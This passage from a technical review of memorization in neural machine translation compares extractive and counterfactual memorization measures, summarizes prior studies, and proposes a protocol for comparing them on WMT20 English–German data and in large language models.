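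This variation arises partly because two very different groups of sentence pairs get low scores. The pairs that models never learn were the least useful for BLEU, while the pairs that any model can translate were the least useful for the probability of correct translations. A developer who filtered training data by score alone would treat the two groups alike.

High-scoring pairs may help because they repeat each other less, so each one has more to teach. They may also keep models from becoming too certain. Dankers found that without them, models gave even lower probabilities to words that were already improbable. (An appendix to the 2023 paper gives the opposite direction, but its main text agrees with the thesis.)

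The hallucination results help address the doubt about the 2021 study. Dankers and colleagues inserted more than 300 different tokens, at four positions, into 1,000 sentences, half of which came from the scored data. For models trained on the scored data, the sentences that led to hallucinations tended to have high scores, but this was not true for models trained on other data. If high-scoring sentences were simply confusing, they should have caused hallucinations in both groups. The second group had only nine models, but the contrast suggests that training on a sentence pair is part of the cause.

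So the same pairs can improve a translation model in general and still be the ones on which it is most easily upset.

### A cheap predictor

Training 40 models is impractical for most translation datasets, so Dankers and colleagues tried to predict the scores from the 28 features alone, using a small neural network trained on English–German pairs. Its predictions correlated with the real scores at about 0.7, and it worked about as well for the other four languages. All five target languages are European and share a script with English, so it might do worse on a language such as Japanese.

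The predictions improved when the network also received signals from one ordinary training run on the full data. The most informative signal was the target's average probability over all epochs, which had a correlation of around 0.95 with OUT performance for English–Dutch. Models learn predictable targets early, so these targets have a higher average than those that take many passes to learn. A single run can therefore give a good estimate of how well a model would have predicted a pair without training on it.

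The features-only predictions were off by about 0.1 on average, which is as large as the whole score of some pairs in the table above. They are accurate enough to divide a large dataset into rough groups, but not to decide whether a particular pair is memorized. The researchers also used the predictor to score 30 million other English–Dutch pairs and trained models on selections with high predicted scores. These models matched or slightly outperformed models trained on a random selection. The clearest improvement was that they hallucinated less, though Dankers calls the changes very minor.

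### High-scoring pairs in larger training sets

Only Dankers and Raunak appear to have scored translation pairs this way since. Besides testing for extraction, they grouped the training data for their distillation experiments by counterfactual score. With 48 million English–German pairs, they had enough compute to train ten models of the teacher's size, each on a random half of the data. Each pair therefore had about five models trained with it (IN) and five trained without it (OUT).

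For the other four directions, they used the original teacher as the only IN model and trained a single OUT model on 90% of the data, which gave them scores for the remaining 10%. They call this a rather coarse estimate. The argument in *TRAP* that a two-model score is unbiased doesn't apply here, because the teacher trained on all the data. Repetition also lowers these scores more than the English–German ones, because the OUT model trained on 90% of the data instead of 50%.

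The researchers grouped pairs by score into four ranges (below 0.2, 0.2 to 0.3, 0.3 to 0.4, and 0.4 or above), with up to 10,000 pairs in each group. The teacher replicated the targets of high-scoring pairs more often than those of low-scoring ones. The student and the baseline, both smaller models, replicated the targets of low-scoring pairs more often.

Dankers and Raunak attribute this to model size, since a pair that other training data does not help to predict takes up more of a model's capacity. This is plausible, but the teacher also trained for three times as many steps. In four of the five directions, the way they chose the groups also favours the teacher, because a pair could score high if this particular teacher happened to learn it well, and they then tested the same teacher on it. The English–German scores come from ten separate models, which reduces this problem, so separate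 results for that direction would be useful.

Whatever the cause, a high score for a large model doesn't reliably predict what a smaller one will reproduce. Nor does replication reliably indicate a high score. The researchers grouped pairs on which IN and OUT performance were both at least 0.8. These pairs can't score above 0.2, yet all three models replicated them at very high rates.

The groups with high counterfactual scores had lower quality estimation scores than the other groups, but higher than the worst pairs in the data. In these groups, the smaller models translated better than the teacher, probably because they failed to copy its somewhat noisy targets.

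The models' translations of high-scoring pairs also had more varied wording. The measure averages the type-token ratio over segments of equal length, which avoids the problem with the ratios that Raunak and Menezes reported. One would expect more varied wording from rare text, not from templates, but the researchers measured it on the translations and did not look for near-duplicates. They also did not report how many pairs in each group were extractively memorized.

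Prashanth and colleagues cite the 2023 correlation with rare tokens and say that rare tokens also predict recollection in Pythia. The support is weaker than it sounds, because rare tokens in Pythia were associated with less extraction.

All the translation scores so far come from models trained from scratch on pairs of sentences. Many translation systems are now large language models, and Dankers cautions that the findings may not hold for them. A counterfactual test would also be harder to set up, because leaving a pair out of the fine-tuning data does not produce an OUT model if the language model's earlier training data included that pair. Bloomz, for example, had already been trained on the test sentences that Tan and colleagues studied.

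## How to compare the two procedures on the same translation data

No paper appears to have made the comparison that Raunak and Menezes called for in 2022, although Dankers and Raunak had nearly everything needed for it. For English–German, they had counterfactual scores for all 48 million training pairs and a list of about 36,000 extractively memorized ones, but they did not report how the two were related.

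The groups into which they sorted pairs by score were too small for this anyway. Each group had at most 10,000 pairs, and at an extraction rate of about 0.075%, a group of that size would contain seven or eight extractable pairs on average. A better method would be to look up the counterfactual scores of the 36,000 extractable pairs and compare them with the scores of other pairs that the model replicated. Someone with both sets of results could do this without any new training. Dankers and Raunak point to a repository with their training and evaluation code, but another group without the saved scores would have to train the ten large models again.

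The contrast reported for language models may not hold for translation. A web page is a single text, while a translation pair has a source, a target and a relationship between them, any of which can be unusual. The heading about studying in Peru probably comes from a template, but a model would be unlikely to predict the omission in its target without training on that pair or similar ones. Such a pair could be templated, extractable and high in counterfactual memorization at the same time.

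### What the separate results have in common

| | Extractively memorized pairs | Pairs with high counterfactual scores |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the target | Below average, though only slightly for English–German | Below average, but above the worst pairs |
| Changes to the source | Model often repeats the memorized output when a late word changes | Model often hallucinates when someone inserts a word |
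| Model size | Large model memorizes more than a small one | Large model replicates more of them than a small one |
| Copies | More extraction with two copies than with one in three of four directions | Slightly lower scores for repeated targets |
| Rare words | Not measured | Higher scores |
| Templates | Common, judging by the examples | Fewer repeated three-word sequences |

The first three rows show similarities, and the last three should show the contrast. The evidence for those rows is limited on the extractive side, and it comes from different models and data.

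Both kinds of memorization are linked to hallucination, but in nearly opposite ways. When the source changes, the output for an extractively memorized pair stays the same when it should change, while the output for a pair with a high counterfactual memorization score changes too much. The same pair could show both failures, depending on where the source changes. The 2021 hallucination study inserted words at the front of the source, which is also where Raunak and Menezes put the exclamation mark that usually stopped the model from producing a memorized translation. A joint study should make the same changes at the same positions for both kinds of pair.

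Dankers and Raunak also measured two kinds of hallucination in whole models. In the first, the model gives the same poor translation to at least five source sentences. The large model did this most or tied for most in all five directions, and the small baseline did it least. The models ranked in the same order for extraction. One would expect this if a model applied a memorized target to every sentence with a similar opening. In the second kind, the model repeats a phrase over and over, and the large model did this least in every direction. A study that combines the two kinds could easily miss a link with either measure of memorization.

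### A proposed protocol

The following protocol is a proposal that nobody has yet carried out. It takes the design that Dankers and colleagues used for their million pairs and adds the extractive test:

1. Sort the WMT20 English–German training data, the 48 million pairs used in both extraction studies, into groups of near-duplicates. Draw whole groups at random until they add up to about a million pairs.
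2. Train 40 models, each on a random half of the million.
3. Calculate each pair's usual counterfactual score from the probability of its target given the full source.
4. Have all 40 models translate the full source and every opening of up to three quarters of its length. Record which outputs match the target exactly.
5. For each pair, subtract the share of OUT models that pass the extractive test from the share of IN models that pass.

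Drawing whole groups in step 1 keeps the templates intact. A random sample of a million pairs would include only one pair in 48, so if a pair had ten near-duplicates, the sample would include an average of 0.2 of them. The million pairs from 2023 are also unsuitable because every English sentence in them is different. Dankers and colleagues also removed pairs in which 30% or more of the source words reappeared in the target, which probably removed many headings and listings full of names.

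Step 5 gives a counterfactual extraction score:

$$\text{score} = e_{\text{IN}} - e_{\text{OUT}}$$

where $e$ is the share of models that extract the pair. Suppose 18 of a pair's 20 IN models extract it, but only one of its 20 OUT models does. The score is 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85, so the models' success depends on having trained on this pair. If 19 IN models and 17 OUT models extract it, the score is only 0.10, and most models would have passed the test anyway.

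The OUT models also serve as the matched comparison that Cooper and colleagues recommend, with each pair as its own control.

Algorithm 1 requires a model to produce the target from both the full source and a shortened one. The two results are worth recording separately for the OUT models, because they reveal what kind of pair the IN models have extracted:

| OUT models match from the full source | OUT models match from a shortened source | Likely explanation |
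|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The sentence is predictable, like the formula that greets the ladies and gentlemen of a parliament |
| Yes | No | The target is a correct translation but contains something missing from the shortened source, such as the name of a sport |
| No | Yes | The target leaves out the end of the source, like the Peru heading |
| No | No | The target is unusual in some other way |

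Only pairs in the top row get a low counterfactual extraction score. The others were memorized through training on the pairs themselves, or at least on something the OUT models lacked.

An OUT model may succeed because its training data contains near-duplicates of the pair or because it is good at translating and guessing. A small change to step 2 can separate the two causes. The researcher keeps a random half of the near-duplicate groups whole, so a model's training data includes either all of a group or none of it. OUT models for a pair in one of these groups are then trained on none of its near-duplicates. For the other half, the researcher draws each pair independently, so groups can be split. If OUT models extracted 60% of the pairs in the split groups and 20% of those in the whole groups, near-duplicates would account for about 40 percentage points. The remaining 20 would come from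 ordinary translation or from looser patterns that the grouping missed.

### Changing one thing at a time

The usual counterfactual score and the usual extractive test differ in three ways. They give the model different amounts of the source, they measure success differently, and only one of them subtracts the performance of OUT models. If they produce different lists, any of these could be responsible. The protocol provides the data to change them one by one:

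| Score | Source given | Measure | Subtract OUT models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual counterfactual score | Full | Average target probability | Yes |
| Exact-match counterfactual score | Full | Exact match | Yes |
| Counterfactual extraction score | Full and shortened | Exact match | Yes |
| Usual extractive test | Full and shortened | Exact match | No |

If template text makes up a small share of the top pairs in the first three rows and a large share in the last, subtraction would explain the contrast, as the theory about copies predicts. If the share jumps between the first two rows instead, exact matching would explain more of the contrast than subtraction would. That second result is plausible because Dankers and colleagues found that changing the measure from probability to BLEU considerably reordered the counterfactual scores.

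Exact match has only two outcomes, so the scores of single pairs are noisy. With 20 IN and 20 OUT models, the standard error of a score can reach 0.16. The researcher could also calculate the probability of the whole target given the shortened source, which gives a finer measure without generating any text.

### Measuring rarity and templates

Two simple measures of rarity are the frequency of the pair's rarest word and the number of near-duplicates. The researcher should calculate both separately for the source and the target. Pairs like "We need a viable suspect", whose target drops a word, need a third measure. Dankers and colleagues used another model to translate each target back into English, then counted the edits needed to turn the result into the source. This distance had rank correlations of −0.49 with IN performance and −0.56 with OUT performance. It affected both so similarly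 that it had little relationship with the counterfactual score, so it can describe noisy pairs without duplicating that score.

Near-duplicate counts depend heavily on the cut-off when sentences are short. Suppose the training data also contains "Why study in Chile? Spanish Courses". One of its six words differs from the Peru heading, so the word-level edit similarity is about 0.83. For "Why study in Chile? University Courses", it is 0.67. The second heading belongs to the same family, but it would fall below both the 0.7 and 0.8 cut-offs that earlier studies used for web pages.

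Template measures should therefore detect shared frames as well as overall similarity. One option is to count how many other sources begin with the same words but continue differently. This is closely related to the extractive test, which also gives the model the opening words of a source. Another option is to replace names, numbers and dates with placeholders and count the pairs that become identical. The two Spanish-course headings would then share the frame "Why study in [place]? [language] Courses".

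Each measure has limits. Many unrelated sentences begin with "I do not", so the shared opening has to be fairly long. Masking names would not group the Spanish courses with the university courses. Masking every rare word would catch more frames, but it would also make the measure of templates depend on the measure of rarity. Programs that find names also make mistakes. Tan and colleagues used one on the FLORES translation test set and corrected its output by hand, which is not feasible for a million pairs.

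A workable rule might be to count a pair as templated if at least five other pairs share its masked frame and the frame contains at least four ordinary words. Without the second condition, all headings that consist only of a name would count as a single template. Both thresholds are arbitrary, so two people should label a few hundred pairs by hand, without knowing which procedure found them, to check whether the rule matches their judgment.

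Using OUT performance to identify templates would make the contrast true by definition, because the counterfactual memorization score is IN performance minus OUT performance. A pair with an OUT performance of 0.9 cannot score above 0.1, whatever its text looks like, so pairs labeled as templates for their high OUT performance would always have low scores.

Other measures taken from model outputs have a milder form of this problem. The ratio in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* and the influence calculation in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity* both depend on how well models predict the text being tested, so they are better as checks than as the main measure. Researchers should define rarity and templates from the text alone, preferably before looking at the results.

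### How much overlap to expect

Suppose 0.25% of the million pairs are extractable, the rate that Raunak and Menezes found in their sample. That makes 2,500 pairs, which the researcher could compare with the 2,500 pairs that have the highest counterfactual scores. If the two lists were unrelated, the expected number of shared pairs would be

$$\frac{2{,}500 \times 2{,}500}{1{,}000{,}000} = 6.25$$

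By chance, the two lists would share between 2 and 11 examples about 96% of the time. An overlap of 250 would be 40 times the number expected by chance, yet 90% of each list would be missing from the other. The results should include both figures, because the first shows that the procedures are related and the second shows that they are not interchangeable.

The figure of 6.25 is too low a baseline, however. A model can extract a pair only if it replicates the target from the full source, and pairs with high counterfactual scores may be more likely than average to meet this condition. Suppose the IN models replicate 200,000 of the million pairs, including all 2,500 extractable ones and 1,500 of the 2,500 with high scores. Even with no further relationship between the lists, the expected overlap is

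$$\frac{1{,}500 \times 2{,}500}{200{,}000} = 18.75$$

An overlap of 19 would look like three times chance, but it would show only that both lists contain a disproportionate share of replicated targets. Fifty near-duplicates from one template may also enter or miss a list together, so the chance range should come from repeatedly shuffling whole near-duplicate groups rather than single pairs.

Noise also limits how large the overlap can be. If an IN model happens to learn a pair unusually well, that chance result can both raise the pair's counterfactual score and make the pair extractable. To keep the same chance result from affecting both lists, the researcher can use 20 models for the counterfactual ranking and the other 20 for extraction. Comparing counterfactual rankings from the two sets of 20 then shows how much overlap is possible when only the models differ. The researcher should also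 try several list lengths, since 2,500 is arbitrary.

### Controls, sample size and cost

Longer sources tend to have higher counterfactual scores, while shorter targets are easier to match exactly, so length alone could make the two lists differ. For each pair on either list, the researcher should choose a comparison pair with about the same source and target lengths, the same number of exact copies and a similar quality estimation score. Both pairs should be ones that most IN models replicate, because other pairs could not have appeared on the extractive list.

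Matching on quality removes part of the effect under study if a template is memorable mainly because a careless website translated it badly, so it makes sense to report the comparison with and without this control. To learn how copies affect memorization, the researcher should also duplicate some randomly chosen pairs before training.

If the share of templated pairs were estimated from the 2022 list of 520 memorized pairs, the margin of error would be about four percentage points, compared with about two for a list of 2,500. Both figures assume that the pairs are independent, but pairs from the same template are not. If the 2,500 pairs came from only 300 families of near-duplicates, the margin could be closer to six points. In that case, using several samples or more than one translation direction would help more than training extra models.

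Training 40 models like those of Dankers and colleagues would take only about 240 hours on one graphics processor. Translation could take nearly as long. For a 12-word source, the extractive test translates the full source and up to nine of its openings. That is up to ten translations per pair, or 400 million for 40 models, which would take about 220 hours at an assumed 500 translations per second. Skipping the openings for pairs that no IN model replicates would reduce this time a good deal.

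These models are small and go over their data 100 times, which may make far more pairs extractable than in a realistic system. Running both procedures on checkpoints from earlier in training would show whether the results depend on the number of passes. With more compute, a more realistic comparison could use ten models trained on random halves of all 48 million pairs, as Dankers and Raunak did. The scores of individual pairs would be rough, but averages over tens of thousands of extractable pairs would still be useful.

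### Which results would support or refute the contrast

The main result should be a difference between differences. Suppose 40% of the extractable pairs are templated, compared with 25% of their comparison pairs, while 10% of the pairs with high counterfactual scores are templated, compared with 22% of theirs. Templated pairs are then overrepresented by 15 points among the extractable pairs and underrepresented by 12 points among the pairs with high counterfactual scores, so the contrast is 27 points. The same calculation with rare words or near-duplicate counts would test the claim about rarity, and could give a different result.

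A large contrast that remains after matching and appears in several translation directions would support the claim. The evidence would be stronger if OUT models extracted many templated pairs in divided groups but few in undivided ones, because that would show near-duplicates were the cause.

The claim would be weaker if the contrast disappeared after matching for length, or if it depended on comparing average probability with exact match. In either case, the two procedures would still find different pairs, but "rare" and "template" would describe the difference poorly. The claim would also be weaker if extraction favored templates but high-scoring pairs were no less templated than their comparison pairs.

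A contrast in the opposite direction, or one close to zero with a margin of error of only a few points, would refute the claim for that dataset. A wide margin that includes zero would be inconclusive. The Peru heading suggests another possible outcome, in which many extractable pairs have templated sources and high counterfactual scores because their targets are peculiar. Both procedures would then find the same noisy translations, and the contrast from language models would be misleading for translation.

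### Adapting the protocol for large language models

OUT models need more care when the translator is a large language model, because the target of an omitted pair may still be in the training data, either alone on a web page or with a source in another language. Tan and colleagues demonstrated the second problem by fine-tuning Llama on FLORES sentences translated between English and ten other languages. For most language combinations it had not trained on, such as French to German, its output moved closer to the reference translations, by up to 16 BLEU points. Pairs with the same target should therefore be included or omitted together, whatever their source language.

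Text without a translation seems to matter less, at least for the score on a whole test set. In *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025) added translation test sets to the training data of models with one billion and eight billion parameters. They first searched the data for the test sentences and removed the roughly 10% of test examples that were already there. Adding complete pairs raised BLEU on those pairs by up to 30 points in the larger model and about nine in the smaller one. Adding only the sources or only the targets had small and inconsistent effects.

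This may be compatible with Tan and colleagues' conclusion that the recall in Bloomz comes from memorized targets, because Bloomz and the fine-tuned Llama had learned the targets as translations, whereas Kocyigit and colleagues added theirs as plain text. A model may need to learn a sentence as a translation before it will produce it as one. Famous text could be different. *OWL* (2025) tested models on excerpts from best-selling books in ten languages and found substantial recall across languages. Shuffling the words reduced this recall only modestly. Well-known passages are therefore poor candidates for the protocol, even if the model never saw them in a translation pair.

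Most researchers can't train 40 large language models from scratch. Kocyigit and colleagues cut their total training compute by 53.6% by training one baseline and starting each experiment from one of its saved checkpoints. Because a branch shares its early training with the baseline, less of the difference between them is due to chance. Their results are averages over test sets, so they don't show which pairs the models memorized. The proposed protocol could use the same branching but give each branch a different random half of the candidate pairs, so that every pair has both IN and OUT branches.

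Ten branches need about as much compute as one full training run if they start after 90% of training, or about as much as seven full runs if they start after 30%. Branches that start after 90% would probably show less memorization than usually occurs. Kocyigit and colleagues found that pairs spread evenly between the 30% and 90% points had a larger effect at the end of training than pairs concentrated at any one point, even a late one.

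The ordinary translation data should be spread throughout training as well. In the *Just Go Parallel* (2025) experiments, a model that received all its translation pairs at the start of training lost all ability to translate once they ran out. Neither procedure would find much memorization in such a model. The choice of languages matters for the same reason. Kocyigit and colleagues added test pairs in Yoruba, Wolof and Achinese to training data that contained almost nothing else in those languages. Even with 100 copies of the test pairs, BLEU stayed below 2.

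Fine-tuning an existing language model on random halves of a translation dataset takes even less computation. The researcher should then compare the fine-tuned model with one fine-tuned on other pairs rather than with the original model. *TRAP* explains that a comparison model trained on the same kind of data also learns the task, so the subtraction removes that part of the improvement. The original model is still useful for finding pairs that can be extracted before fine-tuning. These pairs probably appeared in its earlier training data or are easy to predict, so the researcher should analyze them separately.

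The extractive test also needs a fixed prompt. A chatbot given a shortened source may say that the sentence is incomplete, or it may guess the ending because it has learned a lot of text in the source language. IN and OUT models should receive the same instructions and the same example translations, if any. Exact matching may be too strict for longer passages. *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026) compared model translations of the ancient physician Galen with two published English versions. The BLEU scores were between 0.13 and 0.36, and the researchers would expect 0.5 or more from verbatim copying. They still found partial evidence that the models had borrowed wording.

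Swapping names while keeping the sentence frame gives some evidence when no OUT model exists. Chen, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivar*, did this with 200 FLORES sentences. A language model adapted the content of each sentence to a new place, such as Poland or Nigeria, and people who knew the place checked the result. The researchers also wrote matching reference translations, which Tan and colleagues lacked.

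For most of the 32 models that Chen and colleagues tested, BLEU changed by no more than two points, but for two models it fell by more than eight. A drop that large suggests that the model had overfitted to FLORES, but it could also mean that the new local names were harder to translate. Chen and colleagues therefore also counted words from the old reference that still appeared in translations of the new sentence, which are a clearer sign of memorization.

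Researchers can run only tests like these on models whose training data is secret, so a joint comparison for the most widely used translation systems would have to come from their developers.
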